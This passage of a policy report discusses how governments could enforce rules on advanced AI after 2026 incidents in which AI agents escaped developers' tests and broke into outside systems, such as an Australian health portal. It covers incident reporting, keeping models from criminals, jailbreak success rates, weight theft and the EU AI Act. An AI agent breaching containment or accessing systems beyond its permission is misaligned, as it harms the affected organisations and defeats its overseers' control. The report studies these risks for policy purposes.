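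The Australian case has the most detailed timeline, because the government released its emails. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the agent, which was researching medical spending, broke into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to send an email, which went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the message only the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach either. The government said that no personal information was involved.

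If a treaty had required companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because the 72 hours would have started only when somebody noticed it. In Anthropic's January case, the same deadline would have made almost no difference.

A regime would therefore need ways to find incidents without depending on the developer. There is some evidence that this is possible, since Transluce and the Nightingale Collective both found activity from traces agents left on the open web. Irregular also knew about several companies' incidents before the public did. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as a single issue, which the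 four companies disclosed separately. A rule requiring testing firms to report directly to a public authority would have revealed the connection much sooner. The case also shows the danger of relying on one testing firm, because its mistake can affect every company that hires it.

Governments would need someone ready to receive the reports. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that requires contact points to be available at all times. An AI agreement could cheaply include the same requirement, which might have saved Australia most of those nine days.

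Companies may not want to look for problems in their own records, because a thorough search could produce evidence against them. Some disclosures prompted others, so publicity can encourage honesty. But Australia is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that California has sued the company, alleging that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. If the allegations are true, a lawsuit is a reasonable response. Even so, a competitor that never searched its records would have less to disclose and might escape attention altogether.

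American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI agreement could similarly reduce fines for companies that report quickly, and punish a failure to keep or search the records more heavily than the incident itself. Victims should still be able to sue. This arrangement would not help with companies that break the rules on purpose. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of how often inspectors would catch such a company, because all of the known cases seem to have been accidents at companies that eventually chose to disclose them.

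## How could advanced AI be kept from criminals and terrorists?

The companies behind the accidents of 2026 had licences and reputations to lose, and they eventually disclosed what had happened. A ransomware gang or a terrorist cell will never sign an agreement or let in an inspector. It doesn't need a large data centre either, because using a finished model takes far less computing power than developing one. Distance offers little protection, because someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one place and release it far away, as Trager and colleagues note.

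Punishment is also a less reliable deterrent. A gang based in a country that never extradites its citizens runs little risk of prison, and an attacker who intends to die has little to lose. In The Millennium Project's 2023 collection, the retired OECD contributor thought the greatest risk might come from doomsday cults that want humanity to die out. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, is a partial precedent. It tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

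An agreement would therefore have to work through the states and companies that control what such groups need.

### Four routes to a model

A group could get hold of advanced AI in four ways, each with its own barrier.

| Route | What the group needs | What could stop it | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing a company's service | An account | Refusals, monitoring and customer checks | Users can hide their identity or purpose |
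| Stealing model weights | Skilled hackers or an insider | The developer's security | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Using an openly released model | A download and a few chips | A decision not to release it | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Training a model | Money, chips and experts | Chip tracking and checks on cloud customers | The cost falls every year |

Training their own model is the hardest way for criminals or terrorists to get advanced AI. If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Few criminal groups have that much money, and fewer could recruit the researchers.

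Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and 16 H100s have enough memory to hold it. Renting them at $3 an hour each costs $48 an hour. Limits on the size of training runs would not stop a group that already had the weights from running the model.

### What tests show about AI's help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can hack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

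*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. But no human defenders were responding to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone might do with stolen weights or an equally capable open model than of what an OpenAI customer could do.

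Irregular, the testing firm involved in several of the summer's accidents, used real software and hardware in its tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Two studies from February 2026 suggest very different levels of risk from biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory and randomly gave some access to AI. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group tended to get further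 through the procedures, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is probably because laboratory work depends on manual skill that people learn by watching and practising. Aum Shinrikyo's failure also suggests that knowledge and money are not enough. However, the laboratory study is only modestly reassuring. It used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's, and so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice.

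The evidence on fraud is thinner. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails written by AI. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while generic ones got 12%. In 2025, Heiding and Reuters sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That test included no human-written emails, so it didn't measure how much the AI added. The 2024 results suggest that AI helps criminals mainly by saving them money, since it can write thousands of personalised messages for less than an expert would charge for a few.

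### Harm that has occurred

Documented crimes have been less dramatic than the tests, but some were serious. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) adds that financially motivated attackers used Claude for large-scale data theft. In several cases, AI agents carried out much of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic also blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

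These users had all worked with Anthropic's less capable models, except in one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a copycat. Criminals evidently didn't need the best model to cause harm. But Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed, and it chose the most notable cases, so its report can't show how common such crimes are.

In October, an attacker used a publicly available AI tool against the European Commission. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attacker remains unknown (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*), and investigators knew of no ransom demand, so the motive may not have been profit.

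Attacks may now be spreading. In late September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that no rise in attacks had matched the record number of software fixes. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

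There is little public evidence that AI has made terrorists more dangerous. After a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. He might have found the same information elsewhere, so the AI's contribution is unclear.

### Four legal models

Governments have several existing ways to act together against groups that sign no treaties.

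| Model | What states must do | Who checks | Consequence for a state that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | A committee that reads national reports | No automatic penalty |
| Financial Action Task Force | Make banks identify customers and report suspicious payments | Experts from other countries | Grey list, or blacklist in the worst cases |
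| Hijacking treaties | Extradite or prosecute hijackers | ICAO, for airport and airline security | Diplomatic pressure, rarely sanctions |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Outlaw hacking and online fraud, and share evidence | A conference of member states, once it is in force | Not settled |

#### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology. The resolution binds every UN member without ratification. States must outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as helping or financing such attempts. They must also secure the relevant materials and control exports. Nearly every state has sent the Council's committee at least one report, but the committee cannot force entry to a laboratory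 or fine a government. Many countries still lack some of the required controls.

The resolution already covers part of the AI problem, because it requires every state to criminalize knowingly helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, with or without an AI model. An AI resolution could go further by requiring states to outlaw the theft and possession of designated model weights, make developers protect them, and control their transfer.

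The Council would have to define which weights are dangerous, and a technical committee would need authority to update the list. No permanent member wants terrorists to have these models, so a veto is less likely than it would be for a resolution limiting the members' own AI. Open release would be harder to agree on, because China, whose companies release the best open models, might well block a resolution that treated publishing weights as supplying them to everyone.

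#### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, is not based on a treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and experts from other countries assess how well each state follows them, looking at both its laws and their results. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the "grey list" and has to carry out an agreed plan to fix them. The FATF asks its members to take measures against the few countries on its blacklist.

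Banks and investors respond to the grey list even though it carries no fine. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that countries did much worse at making those laws work. A 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money.

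In an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), cloud companies and model providers would take the place of banks. They would identify their customers and report suspicious use. Foreign experts would review how well each country supervises these companies, and a grey-listed country might lose access to chips or models. Trager and colleagues, who drew on the FATF for their certification scheme, suggest that the scheme may have to start with a small group of states. The FATF began with 16 members.

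The comparison is weaker for models that people run themselves. Large sums of money usually pass through a bank at some point, but a group running a downloaded model on its own chips has no provider to report it.

#### The hijacking treaties

Under the Hague Convention of 1970, a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, so that hijackers have no safe country to flee to. The Montreal Convention of 1971 applies the same rule to sabotage of aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization added an annex on security in 1974, and since 2002 it has audited whether states enforce the annex, for example by checking how they supervise passenger screening.

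Hijackings of American aircraft fell sharply in 1973. That year the United States began screening all passengers and agreed with Cuba, the usual destination, to punish or return hijackers. The two measures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

A government can also shelter its own agents. After a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, Libya refused to hand over two suspects, arguing that the Montreal Convention allowed it to try them itself. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992, and Libya surrendered the men for trial in 1999.

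An AI treaty of this type would need states to agree on what counts as a crime, such as stealing designated weights or using AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack. International auditors could check whether states make developers guard their weights, much as ICAO checks airport security. Prosecution would do little to deter people like the hijackers of September 2001, who expected to die. After those attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and the AI equivalent would be a barrier that works whatever the attacker's motives.

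#### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It requires states to outlaw offences such as illegal access to computers, provides for extradition, and sets up contact points that police can reach at any hour. The ban on illegal access would cover breaking into a developer's computers to steal model weights. The convention doesn't regulate what developers release or whether they check their customers.

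The UN Cybercrime Convention is not in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories in December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications needed for it to take effect. The United States has not signed. The older Budapest Convention of 2001 is in force and includes the United States, but not Russia or China.

Russia first pushed for the UN convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that Russia wanted it to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but that it covers hacking and fraud instead, and that Russia plans to ratify it with reservations. States can also use the convention to request electronic evidence about other serious crimes, which critics fear will help governments pursue dissidents. A meeting in January will consider whether to negotiate an additional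 protocol, which Propp sees as another opportunity for Russia to advance its efforts to control information.

Governments have not settled who may monitor the convention either. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that negotiators failed to agree in January 2026 on the role of non-governmental groups. An AI protocol could therefore take years, and it might give governments new surveillance powers without independent scrutiny.

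Combining the first two approaches looks most promising. Resolution 1540 applies to every country but lacks a strong system for checking compliance, while the FATF has one and can make non-compliance expensive. Neither would remove an AI model that is already public.

### Practical measures

#### Customer checks

A cloud company can ask who is renting thousands of chips, and a model provider can ask for identification before it allows advanced work in biology or hacking. Providers can also vary what a model will do for different customers. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their conversations.

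OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the remaining 8.5% success rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. If OpenAI closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to 23%, but only if the same person could not open another account. Refusals therefore work better with identity checks. The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions undermine both, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the criminal's.

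#### Security for weights

In a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security. The third level should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments. A treaty could require at least the third level for any model that fails an agreed test of dangerous capabilities. But a government that steals weights might later lose them to criminals, so protecting models only against gangs would not be enough.

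#### Rules on open release

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Auditors should therefore test a model with its refusals removed before its developer releases the weights. If the model then gives serious help with biological weapons, the developer could keep the weights private or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this on small models by filtering out hazardous biology. The models lacked that knowledge even after substantial retraining, and their other abilities suffered little. They could still use such information when someone supplied it, and the method may work less well on larger models that can reason their way to an answer.

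#### Screening of DNA orders

Most people who wanted to make a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence would have to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work even when the buyer has an unrestricted AI model, so they complement controls on AI.

But screening has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Every supplier must also screen, or customers rejected by careful suppliers could go to a careless one. A rule modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to make screening mandatory.

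#### Incident sharing and police cooperation

A criminal banned by one AI company can try another. Anthropic already shares some findings with authorities and other companies, and an agreement could make this routine for serious threats. But a mistaken entry on a shared blacklist could shut an innocent person out of every major service, so people on the list would need a way to appeal.

Police need skills as well as information. In the Millennium Project's collection, Irakli Beridze described how his UN institute and Interpol train officers to recognise criminal uses of AI and counter them with AI. Dale Moore, an AI consultant to the US Department of Defense, wanted police to try out possible criminal uses before criminals do. He also thought that only good AI systems patrolling for harmful ones could stop attacks that adapt to defences. Such patrols would need clear legal limits, since police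 could be committing a crime if their program entered foreign computers without permission.

The retired OECD contributor relied more on ordinary people, arguing that a strong social norm against building superintelligence would lead neighbours and colleagues to report suspicious activity. Such reports might expose a cult that was buying chips and hiring engineers, but probably not one person with a downloaded model.

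### Privacy and open research

To catch misuse, a provider has to examine what its customers write. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning a serious attack. A program that flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 495 planners and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be a real threat.

A provider could have a second program and then a trained reviewer check flagged conversations, and send police only the strongest cases. If it reported every flag, police would spend most of their time investigating students, novelists and vaccine researchers. A government could also add political topics to the list of topics that are flagged. Narrow legal definitions and a requirement for a court order would limit that, but not in a country whose courts obey the government.

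Identity checks could also exclude people who may have good reasons to use AI anonymously, such as a refugee without documents or a journalist in a dictatorship. Similarly, some banks have closed the accounts of charities in war zones to avoid trouble under anti-money-laundering rules. Limiting the checks to large purchases of computing power and to the most dangerous capabilities would let most people keep using AI without them.

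Open models also do a lot of good. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to a company, and researchers can study its inner workings. O'Brien's experiments would have been much harder without open research. David Kelley of AGI Lab told the Millennium Project that AGI should be available to everyone, and Ben Goertzel has made a similar proposal. Under either proposal, a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

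A ban on all open release would therefore be excessive, and a rule that applied only in the United States and Europe would not cover the leading Chinese models. Governments could instead forbid the open release of models that fail a few agreed tests, and allow their release later if defences improve. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so without such a rule, defenders have only that long to prepare after a dangerous capability first appears.

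### Stronger defences

Unlike controls on access, defences work whether the attacker has misused a service, stolen the weights or downloaded them, and they do not require anyone to monitor the attacker's conversations. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute recommended this approach to the Millennium Project in 2023, calling for stronger encryption, regular security testing and AI that detects threats.

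AI is already helping defenders. Developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC says that basic security practices would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment.

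Dave Chismon of the NCSC has warned that attackers may still gain more than defenders in the short term. A criminal can try again if an AI tool makes a mistake, but a hospital may harm a patient if its automated defence shuts down the wrong machine. Two models also broke into the simulated network in AISI's test, even though it followed many recommended practices. The NCSC's reassurance is based on the attacks it has seen so far. Basic security may no longer be enough once criminals have models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

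Defences against biological attacks take longer to build than defences against hacking. Better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and testing sewage for new viruses would reduce the damage from both natural and deliberate outbreaks. But even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines were first authorised in Western countries about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, while a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Prevention, through access controls and DNA screening, is therefore more important for biology than it is for hacking, where defenders can recover from most mistakes.

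## Which powers exist today?

As of December 2026, the nearest thing to international enforcement for advanced AI is a regional law, the European Union's AI Act. Under it, the European Commission can test the most capable models, order them off the European market and fine their developers, including American and Chinese ones. Governments' other arrangements are mostly voluntary pledges, talks between states and advisory panels.

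### The EU AI Act

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2 covers companies based outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it, according to the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published in July. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military or national security purposes.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must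 also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The MIRI draft would forbid training above its upper threshold, whereas crossing the EU's threshold only brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Better training methods therefore weaken the EU's rule less than they would weaken a cap fixed by treaty.

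Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has been able to evaluate models itself or send outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand the source code, the model weights and access to the computers that host the model, and ask for everything the developer's employees can reach. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their work, which helps keep their test questions secret. On paper, this is more access than OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators, and a developer cannot legally withdraw it.

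Before appointing a person or group as an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify them. But many of the most experienced evaluators have recently worked with the leading companies, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before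 opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and of a risk of serious damage.

Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, earns $4 billion of its $20 billion annual revenue in the EU, and its model fails the pathogen test there. A ban would be a much stronger threat than a fine, because it would cost Corvane $4 billion for every year it lasted, while the largest possible fine is $600 million. But the Commission could not stop Corvane from training a larger model in its home country or from using the failed one internally.

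The Commission would also struggle to find Corvane's hidden data centre. Officials can search a building unannounced in competition cases, but not under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office runs a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers, which might be its best chance of hearing about the site. Developers must keep assessing their models, but there is no continuous audit by outsiders, because the AI Office tests a model only when it decides to.

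### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

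The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from their tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A panel of 60 independent scientists that advises the AI Office contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Because the requests covered more than the known incidents, a company that left out a case would be giving a false answer to a regulator.

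Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. The decision could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the European Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not accused either company of breaking the law.

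The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law covers models that escape from testing. On the Act's wording alone, the companies have a reasonable defence for any model that was not yet on sale. The defence looks strongest for Anthropic's incident in January, which involved an early version of a model.

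The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" and the agents reached real organisations' computers, although nobody had planned it. It could also point out that some of the models may already have been on sale in Europe. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This last argument is probably the most promising, because a developer has to assess a systemic-risk model throughout its life. The Commission could then penalise a poor assessment without showing that the Act covers the test itself.

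If the companies' defence succeeds, the EU's powers over a model will be weak until it goes on sale and strong afterwards. Any international agreement that borrowed the Act's wording would have the same gap, so its drafters would need to mention internal testing explicitly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six American companies made safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

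1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it hacks other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

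The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no limit on what a company may build, and it does not guarantee the outside auditor access. If Corvane had signed and its auditor found the hidden data centre, the auditor would tell the board committee. The directors could dismiss the managers responsible, but they could also decide to say nothing, since they answer for the company's commercial success too.

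A signatory that breaks its commitments might still face legal action. US consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers, so a company that advertised independent audits but never held any could be liable. Enforcement would penalize the false advertising but would not restrict the dangerous model.

The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Its supporters disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The federal government had also arranged a voluntary review of frontier models in June. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled an earlier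 signing because he disliked the text and did not want to hinder America's lead.

State law is stricter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. As enacted, it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with Corvane's revenue would earn in less than half an hour. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, so many of today's leading models may fall outside the definition.

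### Washington and Beijing

Three days before the accord, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel after a three-day summit in Washington. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a possible way to stop disputes from escalating.

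Neither government gained a right to inspect anything in the other's country, and there is no penalty for staying silent. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union let their leaders communicate in a crisis but did not require either side to report anything. A separate agreement in 1971 required them to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI might require a warning whenever an agent escapes its developer's control and enters a computer system in the other country. Without a specific definition of what must be reported, a government could decide that an embarrassing incident did not qualify.

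A government can also ignore an existing channel. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular technical meetings might make such refusals less likely, because the officials would already know one another and have used the channel for routine matters.

The White House said the dialogue's next meeting would be by November. It is unclear whether that meeting happened or what it produced. The leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes both countries, were also due to meet in Shenzhen that month. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are not binding, so a declaration there could support an AI agreement but could not give inspectors any authority.

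### The United Nations and the Bridgetown summit

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on AI's benefits and risks in a yearly report, which must not tell governments what to do. The panel covers only civilian AI and cannot demand documents from companies or access to models.

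The EU's scientific panel has a similar advisory role, but it advises a regulator. Its questions about escaped agents became part of a request that OpenAI and Anthropic were legally obliged to answer. The UN's scientists could ask the same questions, but the companies could choose not to reply.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every UN member a place to discuss the panel's findings. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its chairs produce a non-binding summary of the discussion. But the dialogue includes countries that other arrangements leave out. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives.

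At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, where leaders discussed AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports his warning that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology. Governments have not accepted the deadline as an obligation, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

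A year is very little time for a treaty with inspections and penalties. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up the scientific panel and took about 17 months to settle its terms and appoint its members. But a narrower agreement is possible within a year. States adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect a month later. An AI framework could follow that example by starting with incident reports and leaving compute limits to later protocols.

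### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at an AI conference in Shanghai, the proposed headquarters. He was concerned that a few countries and companies might keep AI for themselves, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. The organisation would also help governments coordinate their rules.

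The 2025 proposal included no inspectors, compulsory audits or penalties. Members could expect help with training, infrastructure and AI applications, and would give up little in return. This makes the organisation attractive to governments that have no advanced developers to regulate. It could add safety functions later by making access to any models and computing power it supplies conditional on audits. But members would then depend on the host country's goodwill, and the United States would be unlikely to accept the audit results.

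### What governments want

The Trump administration wants to keep America's lead and avoid rules that could slow American companies. At the UN in September 2025, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In early 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the scientific panel's members in the General Assembly. The administration has been more willing to deal directly with China, which lets it discuss accidents without giving other countries a say over American developers.

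China favours a larger role for the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN, and called for risk-based testing and equal rights for all countries to develop AI. It opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers, which would include American limits on chip exports. China therefore has a commercial interest in these principles, as the United States has in opposing central control. China's support for a UN institution is too vague to show whether it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

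The EU wants binding law and has shown some interest in slowing development. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the idea in September. The EU can offer access to a rich market in return for compliance. But the developers closest to the frontier are mostly American, with Chinese companies some months behind, so the EU cannot pace them without help from the US or Chinese government.

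Smaller states do not have a single position, but many want a voice in the rules and a share of the benefits. They have repeatedly asked in the General Assembly for training, data and computing power. Joining a safety agreement that offered none of these would mean accepting limits on technology they have hardly begun to use. Many are also vulnerable to an AI-designed pathogen or a cyberattack from abroad and have few specialists to respond, so they have their own reasons to want controls on the leading developers.

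These aims overlap most on incident reports and on keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists. The UN Cybercrime Convention would help with the second once it is in force. There is much less agreement on who could order a company to stop. The table compares existing arrangements and China's proposed organisation on five functions a full enforcement regime would need.

| Arrangement | Setting limits | Inspecting | Auditing continuously | Punishing | Stopping non-state misuse |
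|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to reduce systemic risks, but no cap on training | Commission can demand code, weights and staff-level access | Developers must keep assessing; official tests are occasional | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developers must guard models and assess misuse |
| White House accord | None | Outside auditor, with no guaranteed access | Promised internally; no set schedule for outsiders | None | Companies promise to monitor weapons and hacking risks |
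| US–China dialogue and channel | None | None | None | None | Possible warnings, with no agreed trigger |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | None | None; one scientific report a year | None | Advice and discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | None | None | None | None | Voluntary cooperation |
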